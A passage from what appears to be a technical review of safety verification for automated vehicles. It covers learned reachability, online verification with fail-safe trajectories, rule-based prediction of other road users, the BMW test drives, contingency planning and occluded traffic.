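If none passes, a learned recovery policy takes over. In Sahin and colleagues' tests with a full-scale car, a professional driver deliberately steered towards the edge of the track, and an autonomous racing controller drove close to the limit of the car's grip. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the track in every session, but a wheel could cross the line without counting as a failure. The tests included no other road users. Sahin and colleagues call the learned set an "uncertified certificate".

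Other road users would also change the problem from one moment to the next. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) trains one network that accepts any arrangement of obstacles. The network needs only the obstacles within the distance the robot can travel in the horizon, plus a fixed margin, because those further away provably can't affect the result. If more than six are in range, the program merges some into larger ones, which is a cautious approximation. In rollouts, a simple simulated car had almost no collisions. But the obstacles are stationary discs, so the reachability game has no opponent.

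### What certificate is left

A trained network never satisfies the equation exactly. If its V is too low, the car brakes unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the car treats an uncontrollable state as safe. Standard training penalises both errors equally.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train a network to err on the low side. They aim for a slightly stricter equation with a margin ε, and prove that its exact solution V_ε satisfies

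V_true − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V_true

The exact solution therefore never labels an unsafe state as safe, and it is conservative only to a limited extent. But the network only approximates this solution, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Jang and Xiao likewise use their own safety theorem as a training target and "do not claim it as a property of the learned model".

Training towards a safe solution helps. In a six-variable game between two aircraft, DeepReach labelled 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while ConDR mislabelled 0.06 per cent. Givens and colleagues then used each network as a filter, starting from states that an exact computation had confirmed as safe. Against a learned attacker, the aircraft collided in 16 per cent of runs without a filter, 9.8 per cent with DeepReach and 7.8 per cent with ConDR. A perfect filter should have prevented these collisions, so even a very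 small share of mislabelled states can still allow many collisions.

In another test, with three cars and nine state variables in total, ConDR cut collisions from 15.5 to 4.2 per cent. The cars cooperated, which made avoiding collisions much easier than it would be among strangers in traffic.

A formal certificate is possible in principle. If the network violates the required inequality by no more than δ anywhere, the planner can treat every state with V ≤ δT as unsafe, where T is the horizon, and this enlarged set will contain all the truly unsafe states. But the bound must hold at infinitely many states, and Givens and colleagues could check only a sample of 200,000. From this sample they calculated a δ that holds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, for 99 per cent of states and times drawn at random.

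The remaining 1 per cent is not a 1 per cent risk of collision, because states do not arise at random in traffic. The method assumes an opponent who may steer towards whichever state is worst for the ego vehicle. If the network is wrong about a few states near the boundary, such an opponent would choose those states.

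## Checking each plan against every lawful movement of others

A planner can stay in controllable states without computing all of them in advance if, before the car starts each new plan, it checks that the plan still leaves a safe way to stop. Online verification makes this check while the car is driving, for the traffic around it at the time. Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues developed the method, mostly at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and partly with BMW.

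An early version comes from Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, who tried it on a Cadillac at Carnegie Mellon University. They aimed for legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Let L(t) be all the places that others could lawfully occupy at time t, Q the area outside the road, and occ(x(t)) the area that the ego vehicle covers. Legal safety then requires

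∀t ≥ t₀: occ(x(t)) ∩ (L(t) ∪ Q) = ∅

so the ego vehicle never touches a place where someone else might lawfully be. The set D contains every movement that is both physically possible and lawful, whereas RSS limits D to what is reasonable.

### One planning cycle

Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian crossing 40 m ahead, and someone is standing beside the crossing, talking to a friend.

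The intended plan comes from an ordinary planner, which may be a neural network. Such planners usually account only for what others are most likely to do. This one assumes that the pedestrian will keep talking, so it plans for the car to drive over the crossing at constant speed.

Set-based prediction then computes everywhere each road user could lawfully be at each moment of the plan. The pedestrian may step onto the crossing at any time, so the predicted region covers the crossing by the time the car arrives, which makes the plan as a whole unsafe.

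The beginning of the plan is still safe, however. The checker looks for the time-to-react, the last moment along the plan from which the car can still avoid every predicted region. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 15.5 m to stop, so it can follow the plan for 24.5 m, or 2.45 seconds, before reacting.

At that point the checker attaches a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that stops the car before the crossing. The car may use the plan only if the checker can attach this trajectory, and then only as 2.45 seconds of driving followed by the stop.

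The car usually does not make the stop. A new plan arrives a fraction of a second later and goes through the same check. If the pedestrian has walked away by then, the new plan can take the car over the crossing. If no new plan passes, the car continues with the last plan that passed and brakes when it reaches the fail-safe part.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how to find the emergency manoeuvre quickly. Their software first tests whether braking alone is enough, and plans a swerve into the next lane only if it isn't. Swerving uses grip that would otherwise be available for braking. If the tyres can provide a total acceleration of a_max and the swerve needs a_eva, at most √(a_max² − a_eva²) remains for braking. With 8 m/s² in total and 6 m/s² for the swerve, about 5.3 m/s² is left.

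The software optimises the car's motion along the road first, then its motion across it. This turns one hard problem into two convex ones, in which a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In three of the driving experiments, the check took 13 to 26 milliseconds. But the software can miss manoeuvres in which braking and steering depend closely on each other. If it finds no manoeuvre, the car keeps its previous fail-safe trajectory.

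### How safety carries forward

The proof is an induction over planning cycles. The car starts at rest in a safe place and stays there until a plan passes the check. Suppose that in a later cycle it is following a plan that has passed. If the next plan also passes, the car switches to it and again has a way to stop. If the next plan fails, the car keeps the old one, including its fail-safe trajectory. As with PassAvoid, that trajectory is still free of collisions because the old prediction contained every lawful movement that others could have made since.

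The induction works only if each fail-safe trajectory ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, call the set of such states the invariably safe set. If C(t) contains the states that are free of collisions with the predicted regions at time t, the set is

S(t) = {x ∈ C(t) : ∃u(·) ∀t′ > t: x(t′) ∈ C(t′)}

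It resembles the viability kernel, except that it changes with time as the predicted regions move.

Computing all of S(t) is too slow for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff compute two parts of it that have simple formulas. One part contains the states in which the car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by braking, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. The other contains the states in which the car can swerve into a free neighbouring lane. The computing time grows only linearly with the number of road users.

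At higher speeds, swerving needs less room than braking. In the BMW experiments, the planner could brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds in either case. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the car needs 28.3 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 m sideways takes 0.94 seconds, not counting the time to straighten up afterwards, so with the reaction time the car needs only 17.2 m to swerve. At 5 m/s, braking needs less room than swerving, 4.6 m compared with 6.2 m.

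These sets are conservative because the checker searches for a single trajectory and so rejects states like the one with the deer.

They are less cautious about standing still, because a car that has stopped behind another stopped car counts as safe. As the San Francisco cases show, whether such a stop is safe depends on where the car is. A later version of the method counts a stop as safe only in designated areas and rules out stopping in a junction.

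### How the predicted regions grow

A road user's possible positions spread quickly. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², its position after t seconds can differ by up to ½·5·t² metres from where it would be at constant speed. That is 2.5 m after one second and 22.5 m after three. Since the car could be ahead of or behind that point, it could be anywhere along a 45 m stretch after three seconds and a 180 m stretch after six.

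Koschi (2021) points out in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* that if predictions were based on physics alone, the automated vehicle could not safely pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because the oncoming car might always accelerate sideways into the automated vehicle's lane.

Traffic rules shrink the regions. Koschi takes them from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and turns each one into a limit that a computer can apply:

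- Vehicles exceed the speed limit by at most 20 per cent.
- They do not reverse or leave the road.
- They change only into lanes with the same direction of travel.
- They keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it.
- Pedestrians stay off the road except at crossings. But if someone is walking towards the road, the prediction lets them cross it, and if someone is walking alongside, it lets them use a strip at the edge.

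A car travelling at 50 km/h, where that is the speed limit, may speed up to 60 km/h but no further. After three seconds it can therefore be at most 7.6 m ahead of where constant speed would put it, instead of 22.5 m without that cap. It can still be 22.4 m behind, because braking to a stop is lawful. The stretch of road it might occupy shrinks from 45 m to about 30 m and stays within the car's own side.

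The program starts with every physically possible movement and removes only those that break a rule. If engineers leave out a rule, the regions are larger than necessary and the car drives more cautiously, but the guarantee still holds. Engineers can therefore use the method without first formalising the whole highway code.

A limit that is too strict excludes movements that people really make. In the BMW experiments, the prediction assumed that other cars brake at no more than 5 m/s², although no traffic rule forbids harder braking in an emergency. It also assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², so a pedestrian who is standing still could cover only 30 cm in the first second. Koschi's default values are higher, at 8 m/s² for cars and 1 m/s² for pedestrians. At 8 m/s², the position error after three seconds is 36 m. The check therefore covers only lawful movements within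 limits that an engineer has chosen.

Koschi reports that none of the 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians recorded moved outside the predicted regions. This supports the chosen limits, but ordinary traffic includes few of the emergency stops that would test them.

### Trials with a BMW

In a 2020 study, Pek and Althoff ran the checker in a BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments, three of which they describe in detail. The car avoided a collision in all 127.

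In the first test, the researchers gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner, which chose speeds at random and made it weave from side to side. A foam dummy car stood in its lane. The planner didn't react to the dummy and accelerated the BMW towards it to about 10 m/s. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the dummy.

The second experiment used a car that existed only in the BMW's computer. It began about 45 m away in the left lane, cut in and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder.

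In the third experiment, the BMW's sensors detected a foam pedestrian at the edge of the lane, and the computer simulated the pedestrian walking into the road at 1.5 m/s. The researchers timed this for the last moment at which the BMW could still respond, to force it to swerve. The BMW moved into the left lane at 12.2 m/s and then stopped. Its sideways acceleration peaked at 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments.

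The trials are good evidence that a real car can compute these manoeuvres in time and carry them out, but weak evidence that the prediction is reliable, because the researchers decided how the obstacles would move.

### A check on human driving

Real traffic is a better test of the prediction. On 13 March 2019, a human driver drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route between two company sites in and near Munich, in afternoon commuter traffic. Pek and Althoff then applied the checker to the recordings, treating the driver's steering and pedal inputs at each moment as the intended plan. They report the results of the drive with the most failures.

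The checker found a fail-safe trajectory in 6,056 of 6,157 attempts, or 98.4 per cent. The researchers looked at each of the other 101 by hand:

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | False alarm |
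| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

By this count, 54 of the 101 failures were false alarms, which is 53 per cent of the failures and 0.9 per cent of all checks. Whether the 18 uncertain cases were also false alarms is debatable. A checker is right to refuse a plan when it can't rule out a collision, but a passenger who sees an empty road would call the refusal a false alarm. Counting these cases as false alarms raises their share of the failures to 71 per cent.

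The failures came in clusters, and all seven that involved the map happened in one incident. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice this. At 50 km/h, though, the car would slow to 35 km/h in under two seconds, and the driver behind would have to respond.

Adding the missing right-of-way rules would remove more than half of the false alarms. The 26 cases of close following are harder to remove, because an automated car would have to leave more room than this driver did. The replay also can't show what would have happened after an intervention, since the human drove throughout.

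### Three planners in recorded traffic

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested whether the checker could make very different planners safe. They recorded a left turn at a junction, a pedestrian crossing a road illegally and a lane change in dense traffic, then calculated offline how an automated car would have driven in each scene.

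In the study, new plans arrived every 0.6 seconds, and a check took 177 milliseconds on average. TUM's press release *The accident preventers* (2020) makes the software sound faster, stating that it evaluates sensor data every millisecond. The study's checker attached the fail-safe trajectory when the next plan was due, instead of at the last safe moment. This is simpler, but it makes the car intervene more often than necessary.

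Two of the planners avoided the most likely movements of others. The third ignored other road users, to imitate a learning system that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. With the checker, none of the three caused a collision.

At the junction, all three planners would have driven the car into a situation where it might have had to wait for a cyclist while in the path of oncoming traffic. The checker stopped the car before the junction each time. The planner that ignored others had built up more speed, so the car had to brake at up to 6 m/s², but it then stood for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the same planner needed constant correction, but its average speed was still slightly higher than the first planner's, at 6.36 m/s compared with 6.09 m/s. In the lane change, every plan passed the check. The car kept a fail-safe trajectory back into its old lane until the gap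 was certain to be large enough, but never had to use it.

TUM concluded that the checker does not make driving worse, but John McDermid of the University of York was less convinced. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, he noted that the car would spend more than half its time at the junction on fail-safe trajectories, which could make it a nuisance and possibly a danger. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London also expected slow, stop-go driving, and thought the method best suited to plazas and to roads reserved for automated vehicles.

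A failure rate of one half is probably too high for ordinary driving, because it comes from a ten-second scene that the researchers chose for its difficulty. On the 17 km drive, only 1.6 per cent of the checks failed. But a city car meets other people most often at junctions, so hesitation there matters more than its share of the journey suggests.

### When others break the law

Legal safety gives no guarantee if another road user breaks the rules. In the pedestrian scene, a man walked along the pavement looking at his phone, then crossed illegally. The car slowed down in time because Pek and colleagues had already noticed that he was inattentive and had relaxed the prediction to allow for him crossing.

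Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield objected that a car's sensors could not tell whether someone was looking at a phone. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex doubted that the system could recognise children. Better image recognition weakens both objections, but engineers would still have to decide which signs of inattention should switch off the assumption that a pedestrian will obey a particular rule. If they switched off that assumption for everyone, the car would have to crawl past every pavement with people on it.

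In every cycle, Koschi's method compares each road user's measured behaviour with the limits it assumes and widens any limit that the person has broken. If a driver does 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the speeding factor rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the prediction then allows up to 75 km/h. If a vehicle leaves the road, the method stops assuming that it will stay on the road. After any such change, the checker looks for a new fail-safe trajectory, because the old one may no longer be safe.

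This helps against a driver who speeds for a whole minute, but it can come too late for a single sudden violation. Suppose a driver runs a red light at 50 km/h, and the stop line is 10 m from the ego vehicle's path. The prediction excludes this movement until the driver crosses the line, and the driver reaches the ego vehicle's path 0.7 seconds later. At 10 m/s the ego vehicle needs 15.5 m to stop, so if it is closer than that to the driver's path when the driver crosses the line, braking may not prevent a collision.

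The rule about safe distances is a bigger weakness, because drivers often break it when they change lanes, as the German and Chinese recordings showed. If a car merges at 15 m/s in front of an ego vehicle traveling at 25 m/s, the lawful gap is 50 m, assuming that both can brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle takes one second to react. The prediction therefore excludes a merge at 12 m, but UN Regulation 157 requires an automated vehicle to avoid a collision in such a case if the other car holds its speed. After the merge, the checker treats the other car as a vehicle ahead and searches for a new escape maneuver, but the proof no longer guarantees that one exists.

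The fail-safe trajectory may also brake without considering drivers behind, because the law, like RSS, makes them responsible for keeping their distance.

Pek and colleagues argue that if a collision happens anyway, the manufacturer can show that someone else broke the rules, which would be useful in court. McDermid doubted that the public would accept a car whose defence was "I stuck to my trajectory, it was his fault". The standard of a competent and careful driver also seems stricter, since such a driver allows for other people's mistakes. A manufacturer could still add a planner that anticipates common violations. The checker would then provide a minimum level of safety, and any further safety from the planner would be unproven.

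### Rules that resist formulas

Some traffic rules contain a number, such as a speed limit, and are easy to formalise, but others require judgement. For example, the Vienna Convention tells drivers to avoid "any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic", which doesn't specify anything a computer can measure.

Right of way is an intermediate case because the rule is clear, but applying it requires a map that records which lane has priority and current information about the traffic lights. The prediction in the BMW study had neither, so it assumed that oncoming cars might turn across the ego vehicle's path, which caused the 33 false alarms.

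Pek and colleagues worked around a vague rule that lets drivers overtake in the oncoming lane only if they do not endanger or interfere with oncoming traffic. Since a lawful overtaking manoeuvre never interferes with the automated vehicle, the prediction can leave it out. The logic is sound, but it also excludes one of the deadliest mistakes on country roads. If a driver misjudges the gap and pulls out, the prediction does not account for this until the car has crossed into the oncoming lane. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 50 m every second.

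### What the checker cannot detect

The first assumption Althoff and Dolan list is that the sensors detect every road user who matters. The checker can handle errors of a known size by starting its prediction from a set of possible positions and speeds. If the car can't tell whether something is a cyclist or a pedestrian, the checker can predict how either would move. For people hidden behind other objects, Koschi adds imaginary road users at the edge of the car's view. But if the perception system misses someone in plain view, the checker can approve a plan that would hit them.

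McDermid noted that the planner and the checker would probably share the same sensors to save money. Both would then make the same mistake when perception fails, so the checker would add no protection in those cases.

Althoff and Dolan allow for bounds on measurement errors that hold only with some probability, such as 99.999 per cent, and concede that the guarantee then holds only with that probability. If errors were independent, a car that checks 20 plans a second would exceed the bounds in one check in 100,000, or about once every 83 minutes. Most of these errors would be harmless, because an error matters only when someone is close to the edge of the predicted region.

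The ego vehicle also strays from its own plan. Althoff and Dolan report that the deviation can easily exceed a metre in an evasive manoeuvre. They therefore also compute a reachable set for the ego vehicle that accounts for wind, rough roads and sensor noise. A fixed safety margin large enough for a swerve would be simpler but would stop the car from creeping through a narrow gap. The BMW study omits this calculation and suggests enlarging the obstacles instead.

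The proof covers the mathematics but not the program that implements it. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University criticised the *Nature Machine Intelligence* article for not addressing this step. Koschi's dissertation gives an example of the problem. Koschi and colleagues wrote a program that searches for ways a car ahead can make a car on cruise control crash. It caused crashes with three ordinary cruise-control systems. It also exposed an error in the generated code of a fourth system, which came with a formal guarantee. After they corrected the error, the search found no more collisions.

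### From test track to public road

The team came closest to automated driving around a real person in a car park in November 2018. A self-driving BMW 5 Series followed a path at 2 m/s while its checker accounted for everywhere a nearby pedestrian could walk in the next 1.6 seconds. When the pedestrian blocked the path, no new plan passed the check, so the car stopped. A few seconds later the pedestrian walked away, and the car moved on.

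The researchers tested only part of the method on public roads. During the four drives in March 2019, the BMW computed its predictions live for 163,715 detected road users over 29,818 planning steps. The researchers calculated the trajectories afterwards because the authorities had not approved automated driving with the system. Road users appeared to break the assumed limits a few times. According to Koschi, most of these cases came from uncertain measurements or incomplete maps, but the rest were real violations.

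Pek and Althoff wrote that authorities would have to regulate the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers could certify the technique for production cars. The UN rules of June 2026 begin to do this, but they require a safety case and do not make legal safety the standard. Meanwhile, researchers have turned to checking decisions by learned systems. SanDRA (2025), for example, applies reachability analysis to manoeuvres that a language model proposes.

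## Planning for several possible behaviours and for hidden road users

Once the surroundings are complicated enough, a planner that allows for everything other people might do rejects every way forward, sometimes in places where a person would simply walk or drive through. The robot then stops or makes needless detours. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem.

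### Why a cautious robot freezes

A common way to predict a crowd's movement is to assume that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, with an uncertainty that grows over time. Like reachable sets, the regions where people might be soon cover all the space ahead of the robot. Many researchers therefore tried to shrink these regions by modelling each person's walking more accurately.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions of individuals can't solve the problem. If a group of people walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap to pass through, even if the planner has an exact prediction of each person's path. A planner that treats those paths as fixed has to send the robot around the whole group or stop it. In one cafeteria run, a robot drove into a wall while trying to make way for people.

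Pedestrians get through such crowds because they react to one another. Two people on a collision course each step aside a little, which opens a gap. Trautman's planner imitates this by computing a joint probability distribution over the paths of the robot and everyone nearby. In this distribution, the people and the robot tend to make room for each other, and the planner takes the robot's path from it.

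Trautman collected data on 488 robot runs through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

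Fraichard had conjectured that visitors kept out of the museum robots' way. Trautman's planner relies on people doing this, but they will make only so much room. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021), which also combines prediction with the robot's planning, models this limit. If a planner relies on more room than people make, a slow robot may bump into someone, but a car at 50 km/h could kill them.

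### A shared start and several continuations

Contingency planning can make a car less cautious without relying on other road users to cooperate. The planner lists a few things another driver might do and computes a trajectory for each. All the trajectories begin with the same stretch, called the trunk, and separate at a branching time t_b. The car follows the trunk while the other driver's intention is unclear, and by t_b it should have enough information to choose a continuation.

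In a review of the field, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write the central rule as

u_k^b = u_k^b′ for all k < τ(b, b′)

where u_k^b is the command at step k on branch b, and τ(b, b′) is the first step at which the car's observations can tell branches b and b′ apart. Until then, the commands on both branches must be identical, because the car can't know which future it is in. This is Da's causality requirement, applied to a short list of futures.

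Each branch must also avoid collisions in the future it plans for and stay within the car's physical limits. The planner rebuilds the whole plan after each command, as in model predictive control generally.

Zheng and colleagues call this approach proactive, because the planner prepares for a behaviour before the car can recognise it. A reactive method responds only after the car has recognised the behaviour, and it fails if the car is in an inevitable collision state by then. Engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly use proactive ones for interactions with other drivers. The review also classes fail-safe trajectories as reactive, which is debatable because the car prepares such a trajectory before it needs one.

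### A cut-in worked through

The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, and a car in the next lane is 24 m ahead at 15 m/s. The other driver will either stay in that lane or cut in at constant speed, and the ego vehicle will detect which in two seconds. It can brake at up to 6 m/s².

If the ego vehicle holds its speed for those two seconds, the gap shrinks to 4 m. Matching the other car's speed then takes 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m, so the two collide if the other car cuts in. The planner therefore can't hold a constant speed throughout the trunk.

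If the trunk brakes gently at 1 m/s², the ego vehicle is travelling at 23 m/s after two seconds and the gap is 6 m. Matching speeds then takes 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.3 m, so both continuations are feasible. A real planner would leave a margin larger than 0.7 m.

| Planner | First two seconds | If the other car stays in its lane | If it cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts after recognition | Holds 25 m/s | Overtakes at 25 m/s | Collides at a relative speed of about 7 m/s |
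| Prepares two branches | Slows to 23 m/s | Speeds up again and overtakes | Brakes hard and stays behind |
| Uses one trajectory for both | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² | Stays behind at 15 m/s | Stays behind at 15 m/s |

The ego vehicle slows by 2 m/s for a few seconds when it prepares two branches. With the single trajectory, it slows by 10 m/s and loses the chance to overtake, even if the other driver never meant to change lanes.

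### Choosing the branching time

The plan is safe only if the ego vehicle can tell the behaviours apart by t_b. If recognising the cut-in takes 2.3 seconds and the ego vehicle holds 23 m/s until then, it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 4.6 m/s. To prevent this, the planner can assume a cut-in and brake if the behaviour is still uncertain at two seconds.

Zheng and colleagues describe the choice of branching time t_b as a trade-off. Branching early lets the planner drive less cautiously, but it may commit to a plan before it has enough information. If it branches late, it has to allow for conflicting futures for longer. If t_b is beyond the planning horizon, the branches never separate, and the planner uses a single trajectory to cover all the behaviours.

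Some planners choose t_b by measuring when the predicted futures become statistically distinct, which requires carefully tuned thresholds. Others use reachability analysis to find the last moment at which every continuation is still safe. In the example, that moment comes at about 2.1 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues point out that while the other driver could still do either thing, the planner has to prepare for both, however unlikely one of them is. In practice, a planner might drop the branch for the less likely behaviour once it gives the other a probability of, say, 95 per cent. The car's safety then depends on how accurate that percentage is.

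### Learning how much room each driver needs

A branch can also cover a whole region of possible movements. The planner in Yang, Zheng and colleagues' *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (September 2025) always computes two trajectories. The nominal trajectory avoids where other road users would be if they held their current velocity, while the contingency trajectory avoids their reachable sets. Both cover 50 steps of 0.08 seconds and share the first five, so the shared trunk lasts 0.4 of the four seconds.

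The planner learns the size of each reachable set while driving. For every neighbouring car, it stores an ellipse of the accelerations, forwards and sideways, that the driver seems likely to use. In the tests, the ellipse started from only 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways. If a driver accelerates outside the ellipse, the planner enlarges it to include the new value, so it soon leaves more room around an erratic driver than around a steady one. The planner never shrinks the ellipse, so it does not become less cautious if an erratic driver settles down.

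Yang and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a cut-in from recorded motorway traffic. A car moves right from the leftmost lane, pauses in the next lane, and then continues just as the ego vehicle arrives at about 20 m/s. They ran each planner three times at each of 11 starting distances, for a total of 33 runs per planner.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance | Mean speed |
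|---|---|---|---|
| Two trajectories, others hold their velocity | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Two trajectories, others accelerate at up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| One trajectory, learned limits | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Two trajectories, learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The car was both safe and fast only when the planner used both learning and branching. It then had no collisions and drove almost as fast as it did with the planner that ignored uncertainty. Planning took 34 milliseconds on average, well within the 80 available. The researchers also ran the planner on a one-tenth-scale car, which overtook another car that cut in erratically. A motion-capture system supplied both cars' positions, so these trials did not test perception.

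The 33 runs are all variations of one cut-in, so the absence of collisions is little evidence of how the planner would do in other situations. The proof also assumes that other drivers stay within their learned ellipses. For continuous driving, it covers only the period up to four seconds before a driver next exceeds one, which the planner can't predict. A car at the initial sideways limit moves 20 cm sideways in two seconds, but if its driver swerves at 3 m/s², it moves 6 m. The planner enlarges the ellipse as soon as it measures the swerve, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision.

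Yang and colleagues note that this gap would close if the planner started with the hardest accelerations that cars can physically manage. But the planner would then have nothing left to learn and would drive at least as cautiously as the second planner in the table.

### Road users the car cannot see

A learned ellipse does not help with a cyclist hidden behind a truck, because the car has not observed any movements to learn from. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The crash reports describe only minor injuries and assign no blame.

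The usual solution, as in PassAvoid and Koschi's method, is to assume that someone is just out of sight. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes software that finds every place where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane. The software discards the edges that don't matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or lanes without right of way, then puts a virtual road user at each remaining edge.

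In the tests, the virtual road user could be anywhere along the edge, heading up to 22.5 degrees to either side and moving at any speed from zero to 10 per cent above the limit. The ego vehicle must keep a fail-safe trajectory that avoids everywhere this road user could go, as it would for a visible one.

At a junction, this rule determines how far the car must see before it enters. If hidden traffic may arrive at 15.4 m/s and the car needs three seconds to cross, it must see at least 46 m along the road. If it can't, it has to approach slowly enough to stop before the junction.

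In one simulated scene, a container at a T-junction hid traffic from the left until the ego vehicle was about 2 m from the main road. Without the virtual road user, the ego vehicle approached at 9 m/s, saw a car too late and could no longer avoid a collision by itself. With the virtual road user, it stopped in time. If the road was clear, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s and could then see far enough to merge.

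The method was more cautious than necessary when a passing vehicle briefly blocked the view. The software had no memory of earlier observations, so it assumed that a fast car might be in a stretch of road that had been visibly empty a moment before. Later methods track where a hidden road user could have moved since the automated vehicle's sensors last covered the area.

### Slowing down before the view closes

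A safety check that considers only the current view tends to intervene late and abruptly. The planner of Nyberg and colleagues, published in July 2026, avoids this by also considering what the car will be able to see further along its route. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps a branch only if it meets two conditions:

- **Hope.** The branch avoids visible road users, assuming that they move as predicted and that nobody emerges from hiding.
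- **Prepare.** From the end of each segment, the car can brake to a stop without entering any place that a visible or hidden road user could reach.

The planner then picks the branch that is best if the hoped-for future occurs. The car drives as if the road is clear, but slowly enough to stop if it is not.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. Its target speed is 15 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At the target speed it needs 25.5 m to stop, so if a stationary car came into view 15 m ahead, it would hit that car at about 10 m/s. To stop within 15 m, it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s.

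They compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden road users and could not stop in time. The second added a safety filter that checked for them, but the planner did not account for the filter. After two seconds the filter triggered emergency braking, even when the road was clear, and the car then accelerated sharply until the filter restricted it again. The full version slowed down early and never needed the filter.

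The test is simple, with one lane and no steering. The guarantee assumes that the car perceives everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. In the crest scenario, nobody can drive towards the ego vehicle, so the set D excludes an oncoming driver overtaking in the ego vehicle's lane.

### Counting on others to give way

In dense traffic, a car that never relies on anyone else may wait a long time to merge. Some contingency planners therefore account for how others will respond to the ego vehicle, much as Trautman's robot does. Zheng and colleagues call a planner passive if it treats its predictions of others as fixed, and active if those predictions depend on what the ego vehicle does. An active planner might move slightly towards a gap to find out whether the driver behind will open it.

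Game-theoretic planners model every driver as minimising some mixture of factors such as delay, discomfort and risk. Early versions made the ego vehicle the leader and the other driver the follower. The leader chooses its trajectory assuming that the follower will respond in the way that is best for the follower. Such a planner pulls out in front of another car because it predicts that the other driver will brake, preferring a short delay to a crash.

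Newer versions allow for more than one reply. A merge may have two equilibria, or combinations of choices that neither driver would want to change alone: one in which the ego vehicle goes first and one in which it goes second. The planner can turn each equilibrium into a branch and follow a shared trunk until it can tell which one is happening. Zheng and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the preferences that the planner attributes to other drivers. If it overestimates how much a driver dislikes braking, it will wait too long, and if it underestimates this, it will pull out too often.

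The guarantee fails if another driver does not respond as expected. For example, the ego vehicle merges at 15 m/s, 20 m in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s. If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s², the cars just avoid a collision. If that driver is looking at a phone and does not brake, the car hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s, even if the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² from the start. With that acceleration, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 25 m to avoid a collision without the other driver braking.

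RSS also relies on other drivers, but only to do what it treats as their duty. In this merge, the driver behind may have right of way and therefore no duty to yield to the ego vehicle.

Zheng and colleagues write that modelling interaction does not by itself make a planner safe. To restore the guarantee, the planner needs a branch in which the other driver does not yield, and every branch must end in a controlled invariant set. One merging planner in their review uses two such sets, one behind the other car and one ahead of it. In the example, the ego vehicle could start moving over as long as it can still return to its own lane. It would commit to the merge only once it no longer needs the other driver's help, because the gap has reached 25 m or the other car has slowed enough.

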